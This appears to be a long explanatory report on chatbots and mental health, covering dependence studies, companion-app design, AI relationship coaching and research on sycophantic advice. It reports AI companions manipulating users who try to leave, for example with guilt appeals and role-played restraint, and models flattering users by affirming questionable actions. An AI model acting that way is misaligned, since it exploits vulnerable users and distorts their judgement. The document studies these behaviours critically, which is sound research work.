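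Psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, is harder for a chatbot to handle because the user may not ask for help or mention any danger. The Washington Times reports that in a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, ChatGPT was 26 times more likely to give a less appropriate reply to messages showing signs of psychosis, such as suspicion or grandiose beliefs, than to ordinary messages. This ratio doesn't show how often the replies were bad. The rate would be about 3% if 1 in 1,000 ordinary messages got a poor reply, but 26% if 1 in 100 did.

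Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had raised the share of acceptable replies from 77% to 91% in a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company wrote the standard and ran the test itself. It had also chosen conversations in which its models were likely to fail, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use. But even a much lower rate would affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million people a week if it had 800 million weekly users. If one in 100 of them received a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

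Tests that send a single message can also miss failures that appear only in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. A chatbot may give a helpline number when a new user first mentions suicide but respond differently to someone who has confided in it every night for months, as the families suing the companies say their children did.

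## Attachment, reliance and dependence

Lawyers, journalists and users often describe people who talk to a chatbot for months as attached to it, dependent on it or addicted to it. Researchers use these words loosely too. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 papers on how people use conversational AI and concluded that terms such as reliance, attachment and dependence refer to different processes. The distinctions matter because some of these processes are harmless and others can seriously harm people.

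### Five ideas and three users

Frequent use refers only to how often and how long someone talks to a chatbot. Reliance means regularly turning to it for something, such as comfort or advice. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, regard emotional reliance as harmless in itself and call it overreliance only when it becomes compulsive, shuts out other people or weakens someone's ability to decide for themselves.

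Attachment has a narrow meaning in psychology, which comes from John Bowlby's work on infants and their mothers. An attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them for comfort when upset (a "safe haven"), draws enough confidence from them to go out and try things (a "secure base"), and suffers when separated from them.

Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot in order to feel all right, and becoming distressed or functioning less well when it is unavailable. In behavioural addiction, which is even more serious, the person loses control over the habit, lets it crowd out other parts of life or continues despite the damage. Researchers often look for six components: the activity dominates the person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes up more and more time, causes withdrawal symptoms when it stops and creates conflict, and the person relapses after trying to quit.

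Three invented users show how these ideas differ. Nadia chats with a companion app for an hour every night, but if it closed tomorrow, she would watch television instead. Tom asks ChatGPT what to say before every difficult conversation with his wife or his boss. Ruth talks to a chatbot at bedtime and cannot sleep when the service is down.

| | Nadia | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
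| Reliance | No | Yes, for advice | Yes, for getting to sleep |
| Attachment | No | No sign of it | Possible |
| Emotional dependence | No | Only if he cannot cope without it | Yes |
| Behavioural addiction | No | No | Only if she has lost control and it harms her |

Nadia may use her chatbot the most, yet she would miss it least, so hours of use are a poor measure of dependence. If Tom still has the conversation when ChatGPT is unavailable, a little less prepared, he relies on it but isn't dependent. Putting the conversation off for a week because he can't face it alone would mean he is becoming dependent.

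Ruth is already dependent, but she may not be attached. Some people can't sleep without a fan running, and we wouldn't say they have a bond with it. Finding that no other chatbot would do for her would be better evidence of attachment. She may not be addicted either. If she talks for 20 minutes and then sleeps soundly, the habit does her little harm except during an outage. If she stays up until four, is late for work and has repeatedly failed to stop, it becomes plausible to call her addicted.

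Questionnaires often fail to separate these cases. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that many scales of "AI dependence" are adapted from scales for social media or smartphone addiction, and that some may confuse emotional dependence with dependence on a useful tool. On such a scale, Tom could score as high as Ruth. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, says that chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis, though some researchers apply the psychiatric criteria for other behavioural addictions to it.

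Signs of overreliance are much more common than visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI, after excluding those that were only role-play. They found at least one behaviour associated with overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. They found visible harm in 12 conversations (10.5%). A transcript won't usually show that someone missed work or stopped seeing a friend, so the true figure could be higher. The people who donated their chats may also differ from those who kept them private.

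### What the MIT and OpenAI trial found

The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI measured dependence directly. Fang and colleagues asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the 981 who completed the trial exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral, professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also gave each person personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology, or a free choice. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

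The four outcomes were loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences). Dependence was low throughout, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

The chatbot format and type of topic people were assigned clearly affected how long they talked. People using the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. People who chose their own topics talked for 6.0 minutes, about a minute longer than people with set topics.

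The results for dependence are harder to interpret. Among people who talked for the same length of time, those who used either voice were less dependent than those who used text (β = −0.11 for the engaging voice and −0.07 for the neutral one). People given personal topics were slightly less dependent than people who chose their own (β = −0.06), but also slightly lonelier.

But adjusting for time can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the mode affected how long people talked. Six minutes a day was typical with the engaging voice but unusually long with text. Comparing people at six minutes therefore compares average voice users with especially keen text users, whose keenness could explain why they seemed more dependent. The trial is not good evidence that voice protects people from dependence.

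Participants who talked for longer each day were more dependent (β = 0.10), lonelier and less sociable at the end of the trial, and reported more problematic use. This is the trial's most widely reported finding, but researchers did not assign anyone to talk for longer, so growing dependence could have led people to talk for longer, rather than the reverse. People who had used companion apps before the trial also ended it more dependent, which suggests that some brought existing habits to it.

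The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for four weeks makes people more dependent. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The study reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) has two further weaknesses. About 61% of the 2,539 people recruited did not complete it, and those who found the chatbot tedious may have been the most likely to leave. The researchers also first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so they missed any that developed in the first few days.

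### A small group of heavy users

Phang and colleagues, most of whom worked on the same trial at OpenAI or MIT, also studied ordinary ChatGPT users. They used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. No person read the conversations. They focused on "power users", who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode.

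Even among these people, most rarely or never showed a given sign, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Emotional use came mainly from the top tenth, and a few people showed a given sign in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users showed no change or fewer signs, while a small group showed more.

A survey of 4,076 users found a similar pattern. Power users were slightly more likely than other voice users to consider ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would distress them, but only a minority in either group called it a friend. Heavy use and emotional use therefore overlap, but many heavy users are like Nadia or have a lot of work to do.

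Similarly, in the trial, the tenth of participants who talked the longest, about 98 of 981, became more dependent and socialised less. The most common combination among them was the engaging voice with no set topic. An appealing voice and a free choice of topic may lead some people to use a chatbot much more, though 98 people spread over nine groups are too few to be sure. An average across all 981 could easily hide serious problems among a few dozen.

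### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and the University of Oxford tested whether a friendlier chatbot makes people more attached. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), they varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had their own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user.

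They controlled this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers can find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait and add some of it while the model writes:

h′ = h + λv.

Here h is the model's internal state, v is the direction for relationship-seeking, and λ sets the dose. The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 at five doses, from −1, which made it cold and formal, to +1, which made it effusive. At 0 it behaved as usual. Users can talk a chatbot out of a written instruction to be warm or cold, but this kind of change is much harder for them to override.

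In the main experiment, researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters and half discussed government policy. They also varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

Following addiction research, Kirk and colleagues distinguished liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the urge to return to it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave a cigarette he no longer enjoys.

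People's liking for the relationship-seeking versions faded, but signs that they wanted AI companionship lasted longer. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was four points, partly because ratings of the cold versions had risen. Over the month, people with a relationship-seeking version reported six points more sadness when conversations ended, and by the end they were six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet people's sense that the chatbot understood them declined over the month.

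Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, about 0.5, and was lower at higher doses. The researchers tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the typical 2025 model was equivalent to a dose of 0.28. Commercial chatbots were therefore already warmer than the unaltered Llama model, and making them warmer would have brought them closer to the level at which attachment peaked.

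The rise in sadness over the month came mostly from the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose access. Some sadness at the end of a daily routine is normal and does not show that anyone needed the chatbot. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. The odds of doing so were about half as high among people who had talked to a chatbot only once, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one session or a month of sessions. Overall, relationship-seeking versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than cold ones.

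The paper's most striking figure is that 23% of participants showed "signals of dependency formation", because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. But this label means much less than dependence as defined here. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two changes had nothing to do with each other, we would expect

0.682 × 0.411 ≈ 0.28,

or 28% of people to show both. The observed share was lower, so the 23% could include many people whose answers simply drifted in different directions.

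The randomised comparison is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 when the relationship-seeking version was combined with emotional conversations. The first result just reached significance, and only because the researchers tested solely for an increase. The second is stronger (*p* = 0.002), and the combination it tested is closer to how people use companion apps.

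This extra wanting did not come with better mental health. After a month, people who used the relationship-seeking versions of the AI had the same emotional health on average as people who used the cold versions, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations. This is good evidence that warmth brings no lasting benefit, at least for ordinary adults who talk to an AI for a few minutes a day. It doesn't show whether talking to an AI helps in general, because both groups did so.

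In Kirk and colleagues' study, people who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they relied on the chatbot more. But Fang and colleagues found less dependence with personal topics. The two results may not conflict, since Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice, which people are more likely to do after discussing their own lives than after discussing tax policy. Fang and colleagues also compared set personal topics with a free choice of topic, not with policy, and people free to choose may pick the topics that engage them most.

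### Features that may foster dependence

The main argument that chatbots encourage dependence more than other products do is that they combine so many appealing qualities. De Freitas compares them with other things people become attached to. A teddy bear is always available but cannot respond. A celebrity seems to have an inner life but does not know the fan exists. A friend can respond with sympathy but is sometimes asleep, busy or annoyed. A companion app is available at any hour, responds to what the user says, seems to have feelings, approves of the user and rarely criticises. People also tend to return to chatbots that take their side, which gives companies a commercial reason to make them agreeable.

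Ease of use may matter as much as affection. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research that compares chatbots to a genie because they grant almost any request instantly, whether the user wants a celebrity in love with them or a research assistant. Human company usually involves some waiting and compromise, which give people natural stopping points.

Kirk and colleagues' participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but its memory had little effect on most measures of attachment. A month may be too short for shared history to matter, and someone who has confided in the same character for three years has more of that history to lose.

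Developers appear to have considerable control over how chatbots respond to a user's growing attachment. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play four users, including a student and a recent widower, who began with ordinary requests. Over up to 12 exchanges, some of these simulated users increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, declared affection for it or let it make their decisions. Two models, one of which had also played the users, then graded whether each reply encouraged this behaviour. When a user did all three, six of the eight chatbots tested gave significantly more encouraging replies than in ordinary conversations. Models from the same company behaved much more alike than models from different companies, which suggests that training choices make the difference.

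The exact size of the effects is uncertain, because the two grading models' scores led to opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons, though both sets of scores put the chatbots in the same order. The test also measured only what the chatbots wrote, so it can't show that a more encouraging reply makes a real widower more dependent.

Some companion apps also make it harder to leave a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues studied this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They had GPT play a user of six apps, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, for example by writing that it was time to head out. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, or 1,200 in all, and sorted the manipulative ones into six kinds:

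- telling the user that they are leaving too soon
- hinting at something they will miss, such as a secret or a photograph
- suggesting that the companion will suffer if they go
- pressing them with questions
- carrying on as if they had not said goodbye
- role-playing physical restraint

More than a third of the replies used at least one of these tactics. One companion wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember?" and another described grabbing the user's wrist. Five of the six apps used such tactics. The exception was Flourish, the wellness app described earlier, which shows that a companion can let people leave without them. De Freitas advises Flourish's maker.

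In experiments with American adults, these tactics produced up to 14 times as much engagement after a goodbye as a neutral reply did. The ratio is so large partly because people normally write almost nothing after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Someone who stays to ask what the secret was, or to object to being told off, hasn't become dependent, but the tactic has still kept them talking after they said they were leaving.

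De Freitas argues that appeals to guilt draw on people's urge to look after others as well as their need for comfort. A user who leaves would then be giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. If this is right, the appeals should work best on people who are already attached. This prediction is untested, because the participants in the experiments were members of the general public who had no history with the companion.

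### When a companion changes or disappears

Outages, updates and closures reveal dependence on a chatbot more clearly than ordinary use does. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, the company behind Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, including for adult subscribers in other countries. Users could still talk to their companions, but some felt that a partner had rejected them.

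Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that De Freitas and colleagues compared this event with OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, which replaced a model that many users had found warmer. The researchers analysed 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about the two products from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Of the posts that expressed this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

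Customers complain when a company removes a feature they have paid for, so angry posts alone would not show attachment. The researchers therefore asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users expected losing their companion to disappoint them about as much as losing other favourite products, such as an app or a car. But they expected to mourn the companion more than anything else they were asked about except a pet. This supports the idea that some users feel a bond, although people are often poor at predicting their grief, and everyone who answered still used Replika.

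*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including closures, age restrictions and the removal of features. The study used the daily language of Reddit forums before each disruption to estimate what people would have written without it, and used other forums to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings increased as soon as a disruption began. The increases were generally larger when the change removed more of what users needed to continue the relationship. Reactions were also worse on several measures when users were poorly supported during the change.

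The study probably overstates the effect of a typical update. Apart from complete closures and losses of access, Do and colleagues included an event only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly, so they left out changes that users accepted calmly. They also tracked forums rather than individuals. If distressed users post more after an update while contented ones stay silent, the forum's language becomes more distressed even if nobody's mood has changed. A post that mentions suicide is a reason for concern but does not show that the writer is in immediate danger.

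Grief is also different from dependence. A woman may mourn a friend for months even though she never needed him to get through the day. To show dependence, researchers would have to find that users could sleep, work or cope before the change but not after it. Forum posts rarely include this information.

Companies could reduce the distress, whatever its exact nature. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. A notice period and a way to save old conversations would cost a company much less than keeping an outdated model running.

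### The sceptical reply

Some psychologists think that researchers have been too quick to speak of attachment and addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, who examined what 12 studies of robots and chatbots had measured. The studies showed that people can form bonds that matter to them, but did not establish attachment in the strict sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers describe a wide range of involvement, with no single path from affection to disorder.

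De Freitas, by contrast, argues that users of companion apps show all four features of attachment. They talk to the app daily and feel close to it, seek comfort from it, grieve when it changes and seem to gain confidence from it in the rest of their lives. He concedes that the evidence for the last feature is the weakest. The evidence for the four features also comes from different groups of people, so perhaps few individual users show all of them.

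The disagreement is therefore partly about how much proof is needed to call something "attachment". The review is a useful check on the field's language, but it is not strong evidence that attachment or addiction never occurs. It covers only twelve studies, the reviewers did not aim to find every relevant one, and the records of their original search no longer exist. The studies may also have failed to prove attachment or addiction because they were not designed to.

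The best evidence that chatbots can be addictive comes from people who say they have tried to stop using them. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports an analysis of 318 Reddit posts by teenagers, in which researchers found conflict, withdrawal and relapse. The first author, Matt Namvarpour, said this suggests "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use". But researchers can't diagnose an addiction from a post, or tell from these posts how common the struggle to quit is. Depression or trouble at home might also lead a teenager to spend every evening with a chatbot, in which case treating only the habit would miss the main problem.

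Researchers could get better evidence on attachment by following the same people and testing all four features in each of them. They could give users a stressful task, such as preparing a speech, and randomly assign them to talk to their own companion, an equally capable but unfamiliar chatbot, or nobody. If users are attached to their companion, it should calm them more than the unfamiliar chatbot does and make them more willing to attempt the task.

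To test for dependence, researchers could recruit regular users of companion apps and randomly block either the companion or another app they use just as much, such as a game. They would record sleep, mood, work and contact with people every day, starting well before the block. They would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in sleep. Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which people gave up AI assistants, shows that such a study is practical, but its participants used ChatGPT mainly for work.

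Users who slept badly for two nights after losing access to a chatbot and then recovered would resemble people who miss any pleasant habit. It would be strong evidence of dependence if they slept and worked worse for weeks, and more so than people who had lost a favourite game. Showing addiction would require more evidence, including clinical interviews establishing that users had repeatedly tried and failed to cut down, had suffered lasting harm and had no other disorder that better explained their symptoms. A sudden block could do the most harm to the people most likely to show these effects, so a responsible study would have to exclude anyone at risk of suicide or reduce their access gradually under supervision.

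## AI relationship coaching and the quality of its advice

Relationship coaching aims to help people deal better with one another, so a coaching app succeeds only if something later goes better with a partner, a parent or a colleague. For a companion app, it is enough that the user enjoys the chat. General-purpose assistants probably do most of this coaching, because far more people use them.

A chatbot can advise on a situation, help word a message, or play the other person while the user rehearses a conversation. Suppose Maya lent her sister £800 a year ago and her sister has stopped mentioning it.

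| Kind of coaching | What Maya asks for | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Whether to raise the loan before a family wedding | She makes a choice that takes account of her sister's position and that she still thinks right months later |
| Wording | A text message to her sister | Her sister understands what she meant and doesn't take offence |
| Rehearsal | A practice conversation, with the chatbot playing her sister | She handles the real conversation better than she would have without practice |

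Most studies measure something close to whether Maya liked the chatbot's reply, which is not in the last column. They do this because researchers can ask her right after the chat. To learn whether the coaching worked, researchers would have to wait and then ask her sister too.

### Meeno's move from advice to practice

Renate Nyborg worked at the dating app Tinder for about two years, finally as its chief executive, and left in August 2022, according to Fast Company Middle East. She then founded Meeno, initially called Amorai. *Ex-Tinder CEO's Generative AI Relationship Mentor Startup Meeno Raises $3.9M* (2023) reports that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital led Meeno's first funding round. The original app gave written advice on friendships, family, romance and work. It launched in Finland in December 2023 and later in Australia and New Zealand.

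Nyborg presented Meeno as an alternative to virtual partners, calling it a "personal mentor" and "not a virtual girlfriend, boyfriend, clinical therapist, or coach" in a statement quoted in Global Dating Insights' *Meeno*. She has also called it a flight simulator for social situations, which suggests that lonely people would use it to practise for spending time with others.

The company later replaced written advice with spoken practice. DatingNews reports that more than half of the company's 100,000 users were men and that the new version aims to help men improve their dating and social skills. According to a promotional profile on YesPress, users take a short voice survey, get feedback on how they come across, and then practise scenes such as approaching someone in a pizza shop or being turned down. Paying users get more scenes a day.

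The change makes sense if users already know what they should say but are too nervous to say it. It also gives Meeno something that ChatGPT doesn't offer by default. Meeno's own figures, reported by Global Dating Insights, suggest that 41% of men aged 18 to 34 in Australia and New Zealand already use ChatGPT for relationship advice.

Nyborg's case is hardest to make for lonely users. Someone with nobody to call may enjoy the practice scenes enough to keep returning to them instead of looking for company. Meeno has a financial reason to welcome this because it sells extra scenes, although clients should eventually stop needing a good coach. Meeno does not appear to have published any study of whether its users go on to have more or better relationships, so there is little evidence for either Nyborg's case or this concern.

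### Rehearsing a date

The nearest evidence comes from Kindling, a dating simulator that David Lafortune and colleagues at the Université du Québec à Montréal tested on 32 heterosexual men who had been single for at least a year and were unhappy about it. The test was a single session of less than two hours (Petrova, 2026, *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men*).

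Each man swiped through computer-generated profiles and then exchanged messages with "Marie", whom he knew to be a program. He practised small talk for 15 minutes, then talking about his values, feelings and past relationships for another 15. In the last 15, Marie acted uninterested in him. A psychotherapist sat in the room throughout and talked with him between stages about any negative thoughts. The men generally felt more accepted and confident during the first two stages and less so after the rejection, but none became distressed enough for the therapist to step in.

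Loneliness, psychological distress and sexual distress fell, and the improvements largely lasted for three months. But without a control group, the researchers could not tell how much was due to Marie. Some of the men might have felt better anyway. All of them had also spent an afternoon discussing their love lives with a sympathetic professional, some perhaps for the first time, and that may have helped.

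The men's hostility, rigid beliefs about gender roles and tendency to blame women did not change. This makes the other results slightly more credible, since men who only wanted to please the researchers might have reported less hostility too. But it is a serious limitation for a coaching product, because a man who becomes more confident while still blaming women for his troubles may get more dates without treating anyone better.

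Lafortune's team has not yet tested whether the practice carries over to real dates. In a 2024 experiment, Omar Shaikh and colleagues at Stanford tested whether practising for conflict changes how people behave in a dispute. Some of the 40 participants practised arguments with a language model that showed them how different replies might turn out, while others studied written material on the same theory. Everyone then had a dispute with a person working for the researchers. Those who had practised used about two thirds fewer competitive tactics, such as threats, and about twice as many cooperative ones. The sample was small and the dispute was staged, but the researchers measured behaviour towards another person, which is what rehearsal is supposed to improve. The result is consistent with the experiment by Dunn and colleagues, in which preparing with an AI made people more likely to go through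 with a difficult conversation.

### Help with wording

Help with wording is attractive because a person can ask for it in the middle of an argument and get a message that is ready to send. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT coached people writing messages of thanks or recognition at work. Readers preferred the coached messages, which were longer and more positive.

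Recipients may feel differently about a message if they suspect that AI helped write it. In 2023 Jess Hohenstein and colleagues reported an experiment in which pairs of people chatted online, some using replies suggested by AI. The suggestions made the conversations faster and more positive, and partners felt closer to each other. But people rated a partner worse if they suspected the partner of using the suggestions. Such suspicion may be especially damaging to an apology, because part of an apology's value comes from the effort of finding the words.

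Users disagree about whether such help makes a lasting difference. In the interviews in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half the participants saw little or no effect on their relationships. Most of this group still wanted to keep using AI, partly because it helped with immediate conversations and kept relationships from getting worse. The other half thought it had helped. One man, who used to miss hints and subtle signals, said AI was the reason he was dating his girlfriend at all.

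Those who found AI helpful tended to use it less over time, partly because they felt they had learned to manage without it. If they were right, falling use can be a sign of good coaching, and a company that judges its coach by how often people return would wrongly count these users as failures. But people also stop asking for help once a crisis has passed, and interviews cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

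### Why people may prefer the worse adviser

Hatch and colleagues ran their own experiment comparing ChatGPT with professionals. They wrote 18 short scenes from couple therapy and asked 13 experts, mostly psychologists, to reply as they would to clients. The experts knew they were competing with ChatGPT. Each group of experts voted for the other group's best replies, and the research team picked the best of ChatGPT's. For each scene, 830 American adults then read either the expert's reply or ChatGPT's, rated it and guessed who had written it.

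Participants correctly identified 56% of the experts' replies and 51% of ChatGPT's, barely better than chance. They also rated ChatGPT's replies higher on five qualities that many therapists consider important, such as empathy and cultural sensitivity. On a scale from 5 to 35, the average total was 27.7 for ChatGPT and 26.1 for the experts. The paper reports this as a large difference (*d* = 1.63), but it amounts to about a third of a point on each seven-point question.

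The gap was much bigger when replies were grouped by who the raters believed had written them. Replies they attributed to a therapist averaged 29.5, and those they attributed to ChatGPT averaged 23.8. Prejudice against AI probably explains some of this gap, but people may also have assumed that any reply they liked came from a human.

The result shows that ChatGPT can write a paragraph that strangers find caring and professional, but not that it would be a good couple therapist, because no couple received any of the advice. Only 18% of the raters had ever been to couple therapy. ChatGPT's replies were also nearly twice as long as the therapists'. In a real session, a therapist might say very little at first, or ask one awkward question and wait. That may get the couple talking, but it looks thin in writing beside three warm paragraphs.

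Couple therapy also has to work for both partners. One partner may find a reply supportive while the other feels ganged up on, and a useful reply may annoy both of them for a while.

Expert judges avoid some of these problems. In *When AI Gives Advice*, a pair of 2025 studies with 210 participants, experts compared advice from language models with the most popular advice on Reddit. The experts ranked the models higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth. This is better evidence that the advice was sensible, but popular Reddit comments are a lower standard than professional advice, and the experts judged the advice as written, without measuring its effect on anyone who took it.

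### Advice that takes the user's side

People can like bad advice about a quarrel because it may tell them they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often language models do this and how it affects people. They report that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

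The figure combines three sets of messages:

- Among 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, humans had endorsed what the person did or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher.
- The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers had chosen only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
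- They endorsed 47% of a set of 6,560 statements describing harmful, dishonest or otherwise questionable actions.

The percentages appear to be percentage points, because 48, 51 and 47 average about 49 and a percentage increase from the forum's rate of zero is undefined. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the ordinary requests, more than twice the human rate.

The ordinary requests provide the best evidence of a bias towards the user. The Reddit result is weaker evidence because the models had to give a bare verdict for or against the writer, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. A model answering at random would have sided with half of the writers, almost exactly the rate observed. To show a bias, researchers would also need to test posts whose writers the forum had cleared, and see whether the models blamed those writers less often than they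 cleared the writers the forum had blamed.

The other two rates leave out replies that took no explicit position. For the ordinary requests, a typical model took a position in only 885 of 3,027 replies. When models did take a side, they usually sided with the user. The researchers also counted in other ways and still found that models endorsed users more than people did.

These tests date from March to August 2025 and covered models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Companies have released many models since, and some have tried to reduce sycophancy, as Anthropic did by training on one-sided accounts of relationships. The exact rates are probably out of date, but the experiments on people depend less on which model is current.

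#### What one flattering conversation does

In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit forum had judged them at fault. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Everyone then rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

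| | Belief in being right, after approval compared with criticism | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people already had views. Even then, a single conversation changed people's belief that they were right by about one point out of seven and their willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point. In letters to the other person, about 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

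These figures compare a flattering chatbot with a critical one, so they do not show how much harm flattery does compared with no advice. The flattering chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". If a neutral conversation would have left people halfway between the two groups, half of the difference came from flattery and half from criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that they had no neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval, which is a reasonable concern.

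Some participants may also have been right not to apologise. The consensus was that the person was at fault in the imagined disputes, but the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous. Someone who always apologises to a bullying brother could benefit from hearing that they did nothing wrong.

Still, the participants were poor at noticing flattery. They described the two chatbots as objective equally often, but they trusted the flattering one more, rated its answers as better and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A warmer tone did not change the flattering chatbot's effect on their judgement. People rated the adviser as better and more trustworthy when they believed it was human, but the replies swayed them just as much when they believed it was an AI. Distrust of AI may therefore protect people less than they expect.

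### One quarrel, two answers

Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) shows how flattery can pass for objectivity. A user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. Part of the model's reply read, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship apart from money.

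The reply never tells the user that they were right, but it softens the lie by calling it "unconventional" and moves quickly from what the user did to the best motive they could have had. The quoted passage leaves out how the lie affected their girlfriend. Cheng and colleagues also found that, in general, flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

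A candid adviser might tell Daniel that he deceived her for two years while she made decisions about money and their future based on something false. The adviser could acknowledge that he wanted to know whether she loved him for himself, but point out that this explains the lie without excusing it. The adviser might then advise him to tell her before she finds out and to expect her to be angry. He would probably like this answer less, but it gives him a better chance of understanding her reaction.

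The candid answer could still be wrong, because it relies entirely on Daniel's account. He may have left out that she took a second job to pay the rent, which would make even the candid answer too gentle. Or she may have emptied his bank account before, and he hid his wages so that he could afford to leave. Telling him to confess everything would then be bad advice and might put him in danger. Training a chatbot to be harsher would improve its advice in the first case but worsen it in the second.

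A good adviser would ask questions before judging, such as who paid the rent, why Daniel started, and what he fears will happen if he tells her. He can still leave things out of his answers, but he is more likely to notice that he is doing it. A mutual friend may already know about the second job, and a couple therapist can hear from the girlfriend herself, but a chatbot normally hears from only one partner.

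Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel could learn something by starting a new conversation and describing the quarrel as the other person would. If the chatbot assures both of them that their behaviour was understandable, neither can learn much from its approval. Developers can do something similar on a larger scale. Researchers at Stanford found that even making a model begin its answer with the words "wait a minute" made it more critical.

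### What happens after the advice

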